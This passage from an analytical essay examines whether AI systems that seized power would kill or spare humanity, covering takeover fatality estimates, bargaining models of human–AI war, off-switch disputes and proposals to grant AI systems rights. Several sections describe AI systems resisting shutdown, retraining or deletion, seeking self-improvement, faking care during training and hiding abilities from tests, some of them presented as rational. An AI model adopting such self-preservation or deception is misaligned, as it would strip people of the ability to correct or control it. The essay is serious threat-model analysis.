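This is well within Christiano's range, which corresponds to delays of between two days and five and a half years. The share hardly depends on how fast the machines travel, if they reach at least 2 per cent of the speed of light. It does depend on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate, which is the standard view but not certain. A machine with no interest in other galaxies would lose a similar share, because the Sun will shine for about another five billion years and a month is one part in 60 billion of the light it has left.

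A machine that travels far would lose much less by leaving us the Sun than it would from the delay. Ord estimates that between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars are within reach, so the Sun is at most one part in 10²¹ of the total. The half a billionth of the Sun's light that Yudkowsky thinks machines would refuse us would be a noticeable loss only for a machine that stays in the solar system.

Sparing humans also means guarding against them. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that taking humans apart would be easier than policing them. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion. That seems right for machines that have already won, but it is much less reassuring about machines still fighting for control.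 Christiano accepts that a weak AI might find killing most people the easiest way to win.

### Greenblatt's estimate

The most detailed attempt to turn this into a forecast is *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die as a result, with a 25 per cent chance that everyone would. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he explains his reasoning, so readers can see where his critics disagree with him.

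He begins with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone if the machines had no motive to prevent it. He gives an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a small one, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. That gives

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

or about a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and works. He then allows a 30 per cent chance that the AIs care a good deal, by which he means enough to spend more than a thousandth of their resources on keeping humans alive. This cuts the risk of failure from 20 to about 15 per cent. Some AIs may also have no wish to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, which includes a 15 per cent chance that it kills everybody. On average, about 30 per cent of people die this way.

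Seizing power could also be deadly. If expansion doesn't wipe us out, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. His estimate includes deaths from failed attempts and from killing afterwards by machines that are not yet secure. Weaker AIs would probably kill more people, because they would have more trouble winning without killing. A slight preference for keeping humans alive would not help much, since an AI that needed to kill people to win would give up far more than a billionth of its prospects by holding back.

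Finally, the machines might actively want to kill people, or do something equally bad to them. Humans appear throughout the material that AI systems learn from, so a system could pick up strange preferences about them, such as wanting to rewire everyone's brain until they approved of it. Greenblatt counts such rewiring as death. He thinks these motives are unlikely, and gives them an 8 per cent chance of causing mass death and a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction.

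The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the total is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

Even this relatively hopeful forecast amounts to some four billion deaths. It also supports the separate-habitats argument less than it seems to, because the argument is that machines would leave our habitat alone, and they could keep all of us alive without doing that. Greenblatt points out that an AI with a slight motive to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and put the people in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software. He thinks that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the machines' resources, but that shelters would take less and software less still, perhaps a trillionth.

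### How a small motive could fail

Greenblatt's 20 per cent covers several ways in which machines might care slightly about humans and still let them die.

Machines might be impatient, and a month's delay matters little only to a machine that values the distant future about as much as the present. If a machine values each year 3 per cent less than the one before, it loses about a quarter of one per cent of the total value by putting everything off for a month. That is more than 150 million times the loss from galaxies alone. Short-sightedness would therefore make this machine more dangerous, although it would make Cohen and colleagues' reward-seeking agent less greedy. Greenblatt adds that an impatient machine would also have less to gain from a slow takeover, and more reason to accept a deal with humans instead.

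Rivalry between AI systems could have a similar effect. If several are racing to expand and cannot agree to slow down, one that stops to build shelters may lose much of what it could have gained.

Machines that would prefer to spare humans might also never get round to it. Organisations are bad at pursuing small, easy aims that have nothing to do with their main work. A mining company may destroy a rare orchid that thousands of its employees would rather not destroy, because moving it was nobody's job. Greenblatt thinks AIs running a vast industrial project might handle such aims better than humans do, but he doesn't rule out the same sort of mistake.

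### Small shares and large sums

Several readers thought Greenblatt had made caring about humans look easier than it is. In the LessWrong comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one objected that even a billionth of the reachable galaxies is an enormous amount. Somebody who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending one per cent of their fruit budget on apples. Likewise, a machine that likes having humans around but has a better use for a galaxy will choose the better use every time.

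A reader on Redwood Research's site offered the following as a case in which slight care for humans would save us. An AI loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. By killing all eight billion people, it would lose as many points as it could gain from eight million stars. But if it loses three galaxies for each year of delay, and a galaxy has about a hundred billion stars, it loses some 9,500 stars every second. It would therefore delay for only about 14 minutes to spare us. In a month, it would lose about 3,000 times as many points as it would by killing everyone.

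The size of the universe weakens the case for sparing humans for a machine like this, because the more it can reach, the more it loses by waiting. If it could never leave the solar system, a month's delay would lose it only a month of one star's light, and eight billion points would easily outweigh that.

Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of whatever it had, even after learning that it was extremely rich. He thinks this is a fairly natural way to care, and that even people who try to do the most good overall would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critic thought this kind of caring was natural for humans but a poor guess about a machine trained by rewards. The repaired argument works only for the kind Greenblatt describes, and nobody knows whether training would produce that kind, the other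 kind, or neither.

The same reader on Redwood's site put the chance that AIs would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If we replace the 85 per cent in Greenblatt's first step with 12, the chance that AIs care slightly and that this leads them to spare humans is only about 10 per cent, and their expansion probably kills nearly everyone. Most of the difference between the two forecasts therefore comes from this one guess.

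Another critic, writing on LessWrong in 2026, expects about 89 per cent of people to die in a takeover and thinks a death toll between the extremes is unlikely. The critic argues that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately, so the machines would either lose or exterminate them, much as airliner crashes tend to kill either nobody or everybody on board. But the critic's own figures put the chance that superintelligence kills hardly anyone at 63 per cent, and the 89 per cent seems to leave out nearly all of those cases by treating them as futures without a takeover. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could well be almost bloodless, because human coups often are and because an AI that was steadily gaining power might achieve nothing by killing people except to provoke resistance.

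Greenblatt has become somewhat gloomier. He later put the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity at about 35 per cent, and the chance of something like extinction at about 25 per cent.

### Where a small motive might come from

AI systems might come to care a little about humans through training. Christiano made this argument in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another essay by Soares. Humans are the main example we have of intelligent minds, and they care a little about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them in return. Christiano reckons that we would collectively spend far more than a trillionth of our resources on giving such creatures what they want. A trillionth of the world's income is only about $100 a year. AI systems also learn from human writing, and companies reward them for acting kindly, so he finds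 it odd to be confident that they would care a million times less than we do.

Yudkowsky answers, in Christiano's summary, that human kindness came from a long list of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their habit of imagining themselves in other people's place to understand them. Soares discusses another such accident in *Niceness is unnatural*. People are good at spotting those who want to make deals but don't care about anyone, so people benefit from caring in a way that others can verify. An AI's developers may find it harder to verify that the AI cares, and a system that only pretends to care during training could earn the same rewards as one that does. Christiano replies that a long list of accidents is not evidence that kindness is rare. If ten different things each made humans a bit kinder, another sort of mind would probably have some accidents of its own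 that did the same.

That is a good reply to anyone who is certain that machines won't care, but it doesn't raise our odds of being spared much above even. Christiano doesn't claim that it does, and he thinks an AI takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people.

A second reason to spare humans is trade with other powers. If the machines eventually meet aliens who would give them something for having kept humans alive, it makes sense to keep some. A stranger version is *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do the other a favour because each predicts that the other would do the same. For example, humans in some unreachable part of reality who had kept control of their own AI might use a few of their stars as our AI would have liked, provided that AIs like ours spared people.

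A machine might also hold back because it doesn't know who is watching. Christiano suggests that a successful civilisation could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and give resources to those that behave well. An AI that had just taken over could not rule out being in such a simulation. If it put the chance at one in 10,000 and expected a millionth of a universe as the reward, its expected gain from behaving well would be one ten-billionth of a universe, more than six times what it would lose from a month's delay.

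This reasoning has the same problem as Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God just in case. There may be many gods who want different things. One of Greenblatt's readers points out that some distant buyers might prefer humans in a zoo, and others a perfect frozen copy. An AI that hadn't yet met any of these buyers could store scans of everyone's brains and wait for offers. Greenblatt thinks it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something as bad for us as death. But the AI would have to find these arguments persuasive, and Soares does not.

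Greenblatt's forecast leans heavily on them. In the later discussion he gave about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on us, and about a 75 per cent chance that trade would supply the motive, on the assumption that the AIs take distant trade seriously and nobody outbids our friends. If the two were independent, the chance of having at least one would be

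1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.84,

which is close to his original 85 per cent. He agrees that they are correlated, which lowers it. Without the trade it falls to 35 per cent. Anyone who is unwilling to count on beings that nobody has ever observed should therefore be a good deal more pessimistic than Greenblatt.

### Whether it would be care for us

Soares doubts that a machine's slight care would extend to the humans who actually exist. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something *like* humans, and would build an improved imitation of us. People who decided to preserve nature might similarly remove the suffering of wild animals or adjust the landscape to suit their taste. He says he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish become wiser creatures who understood friendship, a change the fish might not see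 as a kindness.

Christiano thinks most people would be more sensible. In his view, someone who was trying to help some creatures and found that they hated the proposal would try something else or, at worst, leave the creatures alone, and certainly wouldn't kill them. One reader of the exchange was less sure. He loathes factory farming and would spend much of his own money to end it, but he wouldn't mind a future with no chickens, so his goodwill toward them wouldn't keep the species going.

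Another reader asked why a machine that picked up a trillionth of human kindness would not also pick up a trillionth of human cruelty, such as the enjoyment of an enemy's suffering. If tiny motives can determine what happens to us, tiny bad ones matter too. Christiano accepted that an AI could care about humans in ways that conflict with what we want. He was arguing only that it was unlikely to have no interest in us at all, which is less reassuring than it first appears.

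### What trade can and cannot protect

Machines might also keep people because people were useful to them. Optimists often appeal here to the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. It shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky works through an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. Without trade,

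Freedonia works 3 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 26 hours, and

Sylvania works 3 × 10 + 2 × 10 = 50 hours.

Now suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and only 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Both countries still end up with 30 of each, but

Freedonia works 4 × 4 + 1.5 × 6 = 25 hours, and

Sylvania works 4.5 × 10 = 45 hours.

In the time it takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so both gain when Freedonia trades two buns for one of Sylvania's hotdogs.

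The law takes the Sylvanians' 45 hours of labour as given and leaves out the food and land needed to keep them alive. That labour saves Freedonia one hour. If Freedonia could save two hours by using the Sylvanians' fields itself, and it didn't care about them or fear a fight, it would do better to clear them off. Yudkowsky gives the European conquest of the Americas as a real case. The settlers could have gained from peaceful trade, but the land could be worth more to them than the trade.

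A worker is therefore safe with an indifferent employer only if the work is worth more than the best other use of the resources that keep the worker alive. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, which feeds a body that runs on 100 watts. If the same land were covered with solar panels producing a typical 10 watts per square metre, it would supply roughly 20,000 watts, enough to run about 28 of the H100 chips that Starcloud sent into orbit. A machine with chips and panels to spare would gain from keeping a person only if that person's work was worth more to it than the work of all 28 chips. This might well be true while its robots were still clumsy and its factories needed human workers, but every improvement in the robots would make it less likely.

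Soares similarly argues that we haven't taken cows apart for raw materials partly because we don't know how to turn them into anything more useful than a cow. He expects the number of cows to fall sharply if laboratories learn to grow good meat. He argues that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with us once it could rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner.

### Horses and their owners

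Horses show what can happen when work is worth less than the worker's upkeep. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around the First World War and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs as well as before, but tractors, lorries and cars did the work so cheaply that many horses were no longer worth the cost of their feed, and a good number were slaughtered.

One of economists' two main replies to the comparison is that computing power will stay scarce. Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did every job better, because a chip doing somebody's accounts can't do something more valuable at the same time. This works if the scarce resource is one that only machines use, such as chips. If it is energy or land, machines' demand raises the price of what people need to live, and people are in the same position as the horses. Smith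 accepted this, and suggested that governments could limit data centres' energy use.

The other reply, which Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee made in 2015, is that humans, unlike horses, own property and can vote. If machines push up the price of land and electricity, the people who own farms and power stations get richer, and voters can tax the gains to support everybody else. This is a serious answer to the fear that machines will price humans out of their habitat, but it assumes that courts still enforce property rights and parliaments still control the police. It doesn't help after a takeover, when the machines would decide whether a landowner's title is worth anything.

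The United States has more than six million horses today, most of them for sport and pleasure. Soares would say that these horses are alive because some people like having them around. Those people also decide which horses breed, how they live and when they die.

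## Why two rational sides might still go to war

The separate-habitats argument begins with the premise that rational agents fight only for scarce things that are worth more to them than what they would lose by fighting. If that is right, machines with plenty of everything would have no reason to go to war. Political scientists who study war start from a different puzzle, which is why two sides that want the same scarce thing fight when they could divide it and avoid the losses of war. Scarcity alone doesn't explain that choice.

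### Why a deal should beat a war

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there ought to be some peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon gave the best-known statement of this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to humans and AI.

Suppose the two sides disagree about how to divide resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the war destroys a share *d* and the winner takes the rest. If the AI systems win with probability *p*, fighting is worth

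*p*(1 − *d*) to the AI systems, and

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the humans.

The AI systems will accept any share *x* that is better than their prospects in a war, and the humans will accept the remaining 1 − *x* on the same condition. Both therefore prefer a deal to war whenever

*p*(1 − *d*) < *x* < 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, any deal that gives the AI systems between 0.4 and 0.6 of the total is better for both sides than war. The gap between these two limits always equals *d*, the share of resources that war would destroy, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

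In this model, even machines that badly wanted our farmland would do better to divide it with us than to fight over it, as long as fighting us would still cause them heavy losses. But abundant resources don't guarantee peace, because peace depends on whether the two sides can find a deal and trust each other to keep it. Having resources elsewhere does help, because a machine that would risk a large industry in orbit by fighting over a small part of Earth might accept no share of that part.

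A deal can also leave humans with very little. If the AI systems would win 99 times in 100 and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of the resources, humans could hope to keep between 1 and 2 per cent. One reader of Goldstein's summary on LessWrong commented that learning to bargain would be only a minor part of what ants would need to do to survive among humans.

Wars still happen, and Fearon thinks fully rational leaders could fail to reach these deals for essentially two reasons. They may have secret information about their strength and a motive to lie about it, or they may be unable to commit themselves to a deal that both sides would like. Goldstein argues that both problems are especially likely between humans and AI.

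*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's two conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2023) present the causes of war as unsettled and also cover domestic politics and the psychology of leaders. Goldstein's argument can show only that war is more likely than the simple model suggests, not that it will happen.

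### When both sides expect to win

A deal is possible only if the two sides roughly agree about who would win. Suppose AI systems and humans each put their own chance of winning at 0.7. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting and demands at least that much. The demands add up to 1.12, which is more than there is to divide.

Two sides can be slightly overconfident and still reach a deal. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the resources. If each side put its own chance of winning at 0.6, their demands would add up to 0.96 of the total. Bargaining fails only if the two estimates add up to more than 1.25. If war would destroy half the resources, the estimates would have to add up to more than 2, which is impossible. So overconfidence alone would never start a war that both sides knew to be that destructive.

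Goldstein gives many reasons why it would be hard to judge an AI's strength. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory. Humans and AI systems have never fought a war. They might fight mainly over computer networks, and there is little experience of such wars. Biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on machines. Researchers have limited insight into how AI systems reach their decisions, and the systems can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.

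He accepts that this shows only that the outcome is hard to predict. Two equally unsure sides may still agree that the odds are about even. But he expects humans and AI systems to disagree, because they may draw different conclusions from the same evidence and many people will refuse to believe that a machine can be an opponent at all. People who were certain of victory would demand 80% of the resources, and AI systems would accept the remaining 20% only if they put their own chance of winning at 25% or less.

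The two sides could in principle settle the disagreement by showing each other what they can do. But each has a motive to bluff, and some advantages disappear once the other side learns of them. If an AI had found a way to shut down the electricity grid, explaining the method to humans would prove the AI's strength but also let them fix the weakness.

Humans can copy an AI system and run it through thousands of simulated crises, which no general could do with a human enemy. This works less well if the system recognises the simulations and hides what it can do. Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in war, more research into the internal workings of AI systems, and war games. He also suggests building AI systems that analyse evidence much as humans do, so that both sides would reach similar estimates of their odds of winning.

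Living apart would make all of this harder. Inspectors can visit a data centre in Virginia, but not a factory on Mercury.

### When one side is growing stronger

Two sides that agree on the current odds of winning a war may still fight if they expect those odds to change. In a simple example, humans and AI systems bargain in two rounds, each over a new stock of resources worth 1. Humans would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first round but 0.2 in the second, because the AI systems are improving. War destroys a fifth of the resources, and the winner of a first-round war takes what is left in both rounds.

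If the humans fight at once, they can expect

0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28.

If they keep the peace, the most the AI can give them in the first round is everything, which is worth 1. In the second round, war would be worth only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to them, so an AI that makes the last offer has no need to give them more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.16 = 1.16,

and the humans do better to attack while they are strong.

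The AI can expect only 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.32 from the war, and both sides would do better under a peace that gave humans 1.3 and the AI 0.7. But that deal requires the AI to hand over 0.3 in the second round, when it could get away with giving 0.16. The humans know in advance that nothing would hold the AI to its promise, so the two sides face a commitment problem.

The result depends on who makes the last offer and how far power shifts. If the humans made the last offer, they could claim up to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 in the second round, and peace could be worth as much as 1.36 to them. Even if the AI made it, the humans would have no reason to attack as long as their chance of winning fell no lower than 0.35.

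Scholars often call this the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Athens' growing power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Goldstein also mentions that Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, before Iraq could build a bomb. The weaker side may also strike first if it expects an attack.

AI could produce larger and faster shifts in power than any state has. Models improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power to train them, and Goldstein expects AI systems to help design their successors, so each improvement might speed up the next. He also points to abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear when researchers give partial credit. The dispute matters because rational sides may be able to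 bargain through a gradual shift, as Goldstein notes. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) likewise finds that bargaining breaks down when power shifts are large and rapid.

Powell also discusses the advantage of striking first, which can produce the same deadlock as overconfidence even if neither side has made a mistake. If whichever side attacks first wins with probability 0.7, each can correctly expect 0.56 from attacking first.

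Separate habitats could help, because an AI with copies on the Moon as well as on Earth has less to fear from a surprise attack and so less reason to launch one. But either side could still grow stronger behind its border, and a move into space would itself be a large shift in power. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving AI systems. The AI systems may want to improve themselves, however, and these limits would then be one of the things the two sides are fighting about.

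### Stakes that no border can divide

Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to argue about two things in particular. Humans will want to be able to switch AI systems off, and the AI systems will want to prevent this. AI systems will also want to improve themselves, and humans will want to stop them from becoming too strong.

Compromise is hard because any concession changes the balance of power. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning a war, and war would destroy 20% of the resources. The AI systems can then insist on at least 40% of the resources. If, in return for a generous share, they accept an off-switch that works some of the time, their chance of winning falls to 30%, and humans then need to offer them only 24%. Granting the AI systems a right to limited self-improvement would instead weaken humans in the next round of bargaining. Goldstein compares such stakes to the Golan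 Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Whoever held the high ground had a military advantage, so neither side could safely give it up.

Fearon allowed that if the disputed thing can't be divided, there might be no deal that both sides prefer to war. Powell disagrees, because the two sides could draw lots for it, with odds that match their chances in a war, and avoid the destruction. Commitment is again the obstacle, since the loser would have to hand over the prize. An AI that lost a draw over the off-switch would have to let humans install the switch, and would then have no way to make them keep the rest of the bargain.

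Neither dispute is about land or materials. Humans could switch off a computer in orbit by radio, and that threatens the computer's goals as much as a switch in the next room would. An AI that redesigns itself on the seabed becomes a more dangerous opponent everywhere. Machines could have all the metal and sunlight they wanted and still have both disputes with us, which contradicts the premise that only scarcity gives either side a reason to fight.

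### Limits that both sides can recognise

The other commitment problem Goldstein discusses concerns how far a war spreads more than how it begins. He presents the choice between total and limited war as a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating, but only if each expects the other to do the same. The AI's result comes first in each cell.

| | Humans fight a total war | Humans fight a limited war |
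|---|---|---|
| AI fights a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| AI fights a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone ends up with nothing. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same.

Enemies often cannot discuss limits, so they need ones that both can recognise without talking. Schelling called these focal points. If several people win a prize only by naming the same number, most will choose 1, because it stands out. In war, rivers, coastlines and national borders stand out in the same way, as does the difference between nuclear and ordinary explosives. During the Korean War, China and the United States fought each other in Korea but did not try to conquer each other's territory. Schelling thought an island made an especially good limit because the water's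 edge is an obvious place to stop, whereas an army that has given up half an island has no obvious reason to keep the other half.

Most such limits also need some symmetry between the two sides. In 1962 the American defence secretary Robert McNamara said the United States should aim at an enemy's forces, not its civilians, to give the enemy a strong reason to spare American cities. That reasoning depends on both sides having cities.

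AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. If an AI released a deadly virus, humans could not retaliate in kind, so the usual mutual restraint on biological weapons would be missing. Distance would also do less to limit war than it does among humans, whose armies find it harder to control territory far from home. Many AI systems run in data centres inside or near cities. Humans could not bomb these data centres without killing their own people, and an AI that wanted to protect its computers might try to take control of the surrounding city.

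Goldstein concludes that a war between AI and humans might escalate to total war even if neither side wanted it to. That seems right, but it is less clear how the risk of escalation would affect the chance of war. If both sides expected war to destroy half the resources instead of a fifth, many more deals would leave both better off than fighting. The risk of escalation could therefore make war less likely, though more destructive, unless it also persuaded each side that only a sudden, crushing attack would keep it safe.

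### A country for machines

One of Goldstein's remedies is to give AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica. A war might then be about where the border should run instead of which side should survive. This is a stronger argument for separate habitats than Svedic's, which was that machines would be peaceful because they wouldn't need our land. Goldstein wants machines to have land because it would give both sides a border they could recognise and give the machines something to lose.

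The plan would need a lot of diplomacy because governments would have to replace the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bans military activity there and puts territorial claims on hold. Computers in Antarctica would depend on power stations and spare parts brought by ship. Humans might find this reassuring, but the AI systems would see that a blockade could shut them down. A program can also run in Antarctica and Frankfurt at the same time, so the border would limit a war only if most of what the AI systems cared about was behind it.

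Goldstein suggests other ways to create symmetry. Designers could keep military and civilian AI systems clearly separate, or give AI systems physical bodies, so that both sides would have reason to limit the use of weapons. He also adapts a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard. Humans could publish a "price list" that matched each city with a cluster of computers, so that an AI would know what it would lose by destroying the city.

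Democracies have rarely if ever fought wars with one another, so Goldstein also suggests either making AI systems citizens of existing democracies or helping them found a democratic state. This is in tension with his idea of making AI systems so different in design that they would have trouble organising a revolt, because systems that can't organise a revolt probably can't sign a peace treaty on behalf of all the others either.

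### The attempt to control machines

Svedic forecast peace, but he made an exception for human attempts to control a superintelligence, which would give it a reason to fight. This exception is broader than it looks because owners already control their AI systems. Anyone who builds a superintelligence will probably want to control it from the first day, long before it could move to the deep sea or the asteroid belt.

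Today's law encourages owners to keep control of their AI systems. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI system is property, which its owner may retrain or delete at will. They argue that a company would have good reason to delete even a moderately misaligned system, because a system that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. The system has equally good reason to resist. If it did, the police and perhaps the army would help the company, so the system might treat all of humanity as its enemy. The company would get most of the benefit of shutting the system down, while everybody else would share the risk that it fought back.

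They describe the result with a simple game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Only the ranking of the numbers matters, not their exact values. The AI's result is again listed first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

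Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side does nothing, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma.

In this game, neither side can count on the peaceful outcome that the separate-habitats argument predicts, in which the two sides ignore each other. Distance would change that only if it brought the prize for a surprise attack below 3,000, either by making an attack require more resources or by making the other side's possessions less useful.

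Salib and Goldstein think several remedies would fail. Threatening an AI with punishment achieves little if it already expects to be deleted. A mutual promise not to attack would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a war. A right not to be deleted might help, but only in some versions of the game. Under the numbers above, it could lead AI systems to accept exploitation as better than war. If the payoff for a surprise attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right would work. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AI.

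### Peace through contracts

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. An AI could then trade a new vaccine for computing time, and a court could enforce the bargain because it was small. In their model, each trade gives each side 3 units. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by a surprise attack. Peace becomes the better choice because war would end all future trade.

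Some evidence suggests that trade has this effect among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in recent times in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

Even with contracts, the game in the model is a stag hunt, as Salib and Goldstein say, so a side that expects an attack should still attack. With the numbers above, if future trade is worth 5,001, an AI should keep the peace only if it is at least 99.9 per cent sure that humans will. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only about 17 per cent sure. The prospect of barely profitable trade would therefore do little to reassure a side that fears an attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would also help to reassure them,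 because it would signal that humans intended to cooperate.

Valuing the future less than the present could mean that no number of trades is enough, although they also say that it would, in general, only mean more trades were needed. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3,000. The total can reach 5,000 only if the decline is less than 0.06 per cent per trade. The same arithmetic applies if there is a small chance each time that trading will end, for example because the AI has built a robot that does the human's job.

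AI systems might also use their earnings to become so strong that they no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein think the law could attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. They also suggest a mechanism that would cripple advanced chip production if AI systems attacked, which would hurt AI systems much more than humans. But if AI systems lose their rights by improving themselves, granting those rights doesn't resolve the conflict over self-improvement.

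Salib and Goldstein's outlook is gloomy partly because they model relations between humans and AI as a prisoner's dilemma. They acknowledge that the real structure might be different, and that they chose this game partly because it is the hardest to escape. They also treat humanity as a single player. In reality, one company might delete its AI systems while another traded with them, and a government that wanted peace might be unable to stop one that didn't. These divisions would make attacks easier to provoke, but they would also give AI systems human allies, whom they would lose by attacking everybody.

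If Salib and Goldstein are right that trade keeps the peace, complete separation between humans and machines could be dangerous. In mkualquiera's scenario, the two sides end up with almost nothing to exchange. The machines would then lose almost no trade by attacking us, and peace would depend only on whether Earth was worth the resources needed to take it.

### Whether machines could make better promises

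Most of these failures involve promises that the other side cannot check. AI systems might be better than humans at making verifiable promises, because others could in principle inspect the code and numbers that make them up.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how two players could solve a prisoner's dilemma by submitting programs that can read each other before making their moves. Suppose both players submit a program that keeps the peace if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. There is no war, and neither player can gain by submitting a more aggressive program, because the other's program would detect the change and attack.

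Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton extended the idea to secrets in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). Their programs can reveal private information only if the other side has committed itself in a suitable way, and they prove that under certain conditions this removes the waste that secrecy causes. An AI could then prove that it was able to shut down the grid, and humans would not get the chance to repair the weakness before agreeing on terms.

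The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent severe conflicts involving AI, lists more practical methods in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. Tools for examining an AI's internal workings might verify that it means to keep a commitment. An AI could also leave future bargaining to a successor trained to follow certain rules, or write strong norms of impartiality into a document that outsiders could check.

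This could matter a great deal for power shifts. In the two-round example, the humans attack because they can't trust the AI to hand over 0.3 once it is strong. If they could verify that promise, they would have no reason to attack and would not need to make an equally credible promise in return. But nobody can yet inspect an advanced AI well enough to be sure what it will do years later. It would also be hard to rule out a second copy that had made no promise.

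The same abilities could also make threats more credible. If two AI systems each irrevocably commit to demanding 60% of the resources, they will fight, even though both would have accepted half. One solution the Center on Long-Term Risk considers is to keep an AI's demands separate from a rule that lets it renegotiate if those demands clash with the other side's. Its research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the losses from failed bargaining may become much larger as the parties become more capable.

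Humans have nothing comparable to offer. A government can pass a law that protects AI systems, but a later government can repeal it, and inspecting people's brains won't show whether that will happen. So machines may find it easier to make peace with one another than with humans.

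## How machines living apart could themselves be a threat

Machines that moved to the asteroid belt could still affect Earth, and people on Earth would know it. The last premise of the separate-habitats argument is that only scarcity gives either side a reason to fight. Disputes over off-switches and self-improvement already count against that premise. Distance could add to these disputes, because humans would find it much harder to watch or stop distant machines.

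### Stopping the machines before they leave

In *The Artilect War* (2001), the computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicts a war between humans over whether to build machines of godlike intelligence, which he calls artilects. "Cosmists" want to build them and accept the risk that artilects will exterminate us, while "Terrans" consider any such risk unacceptable. De Garis, who was trying to build artificial brains himself, admits to being a Cosmist at heart, but he loses sleep over the thought that his work might help cause such a war.

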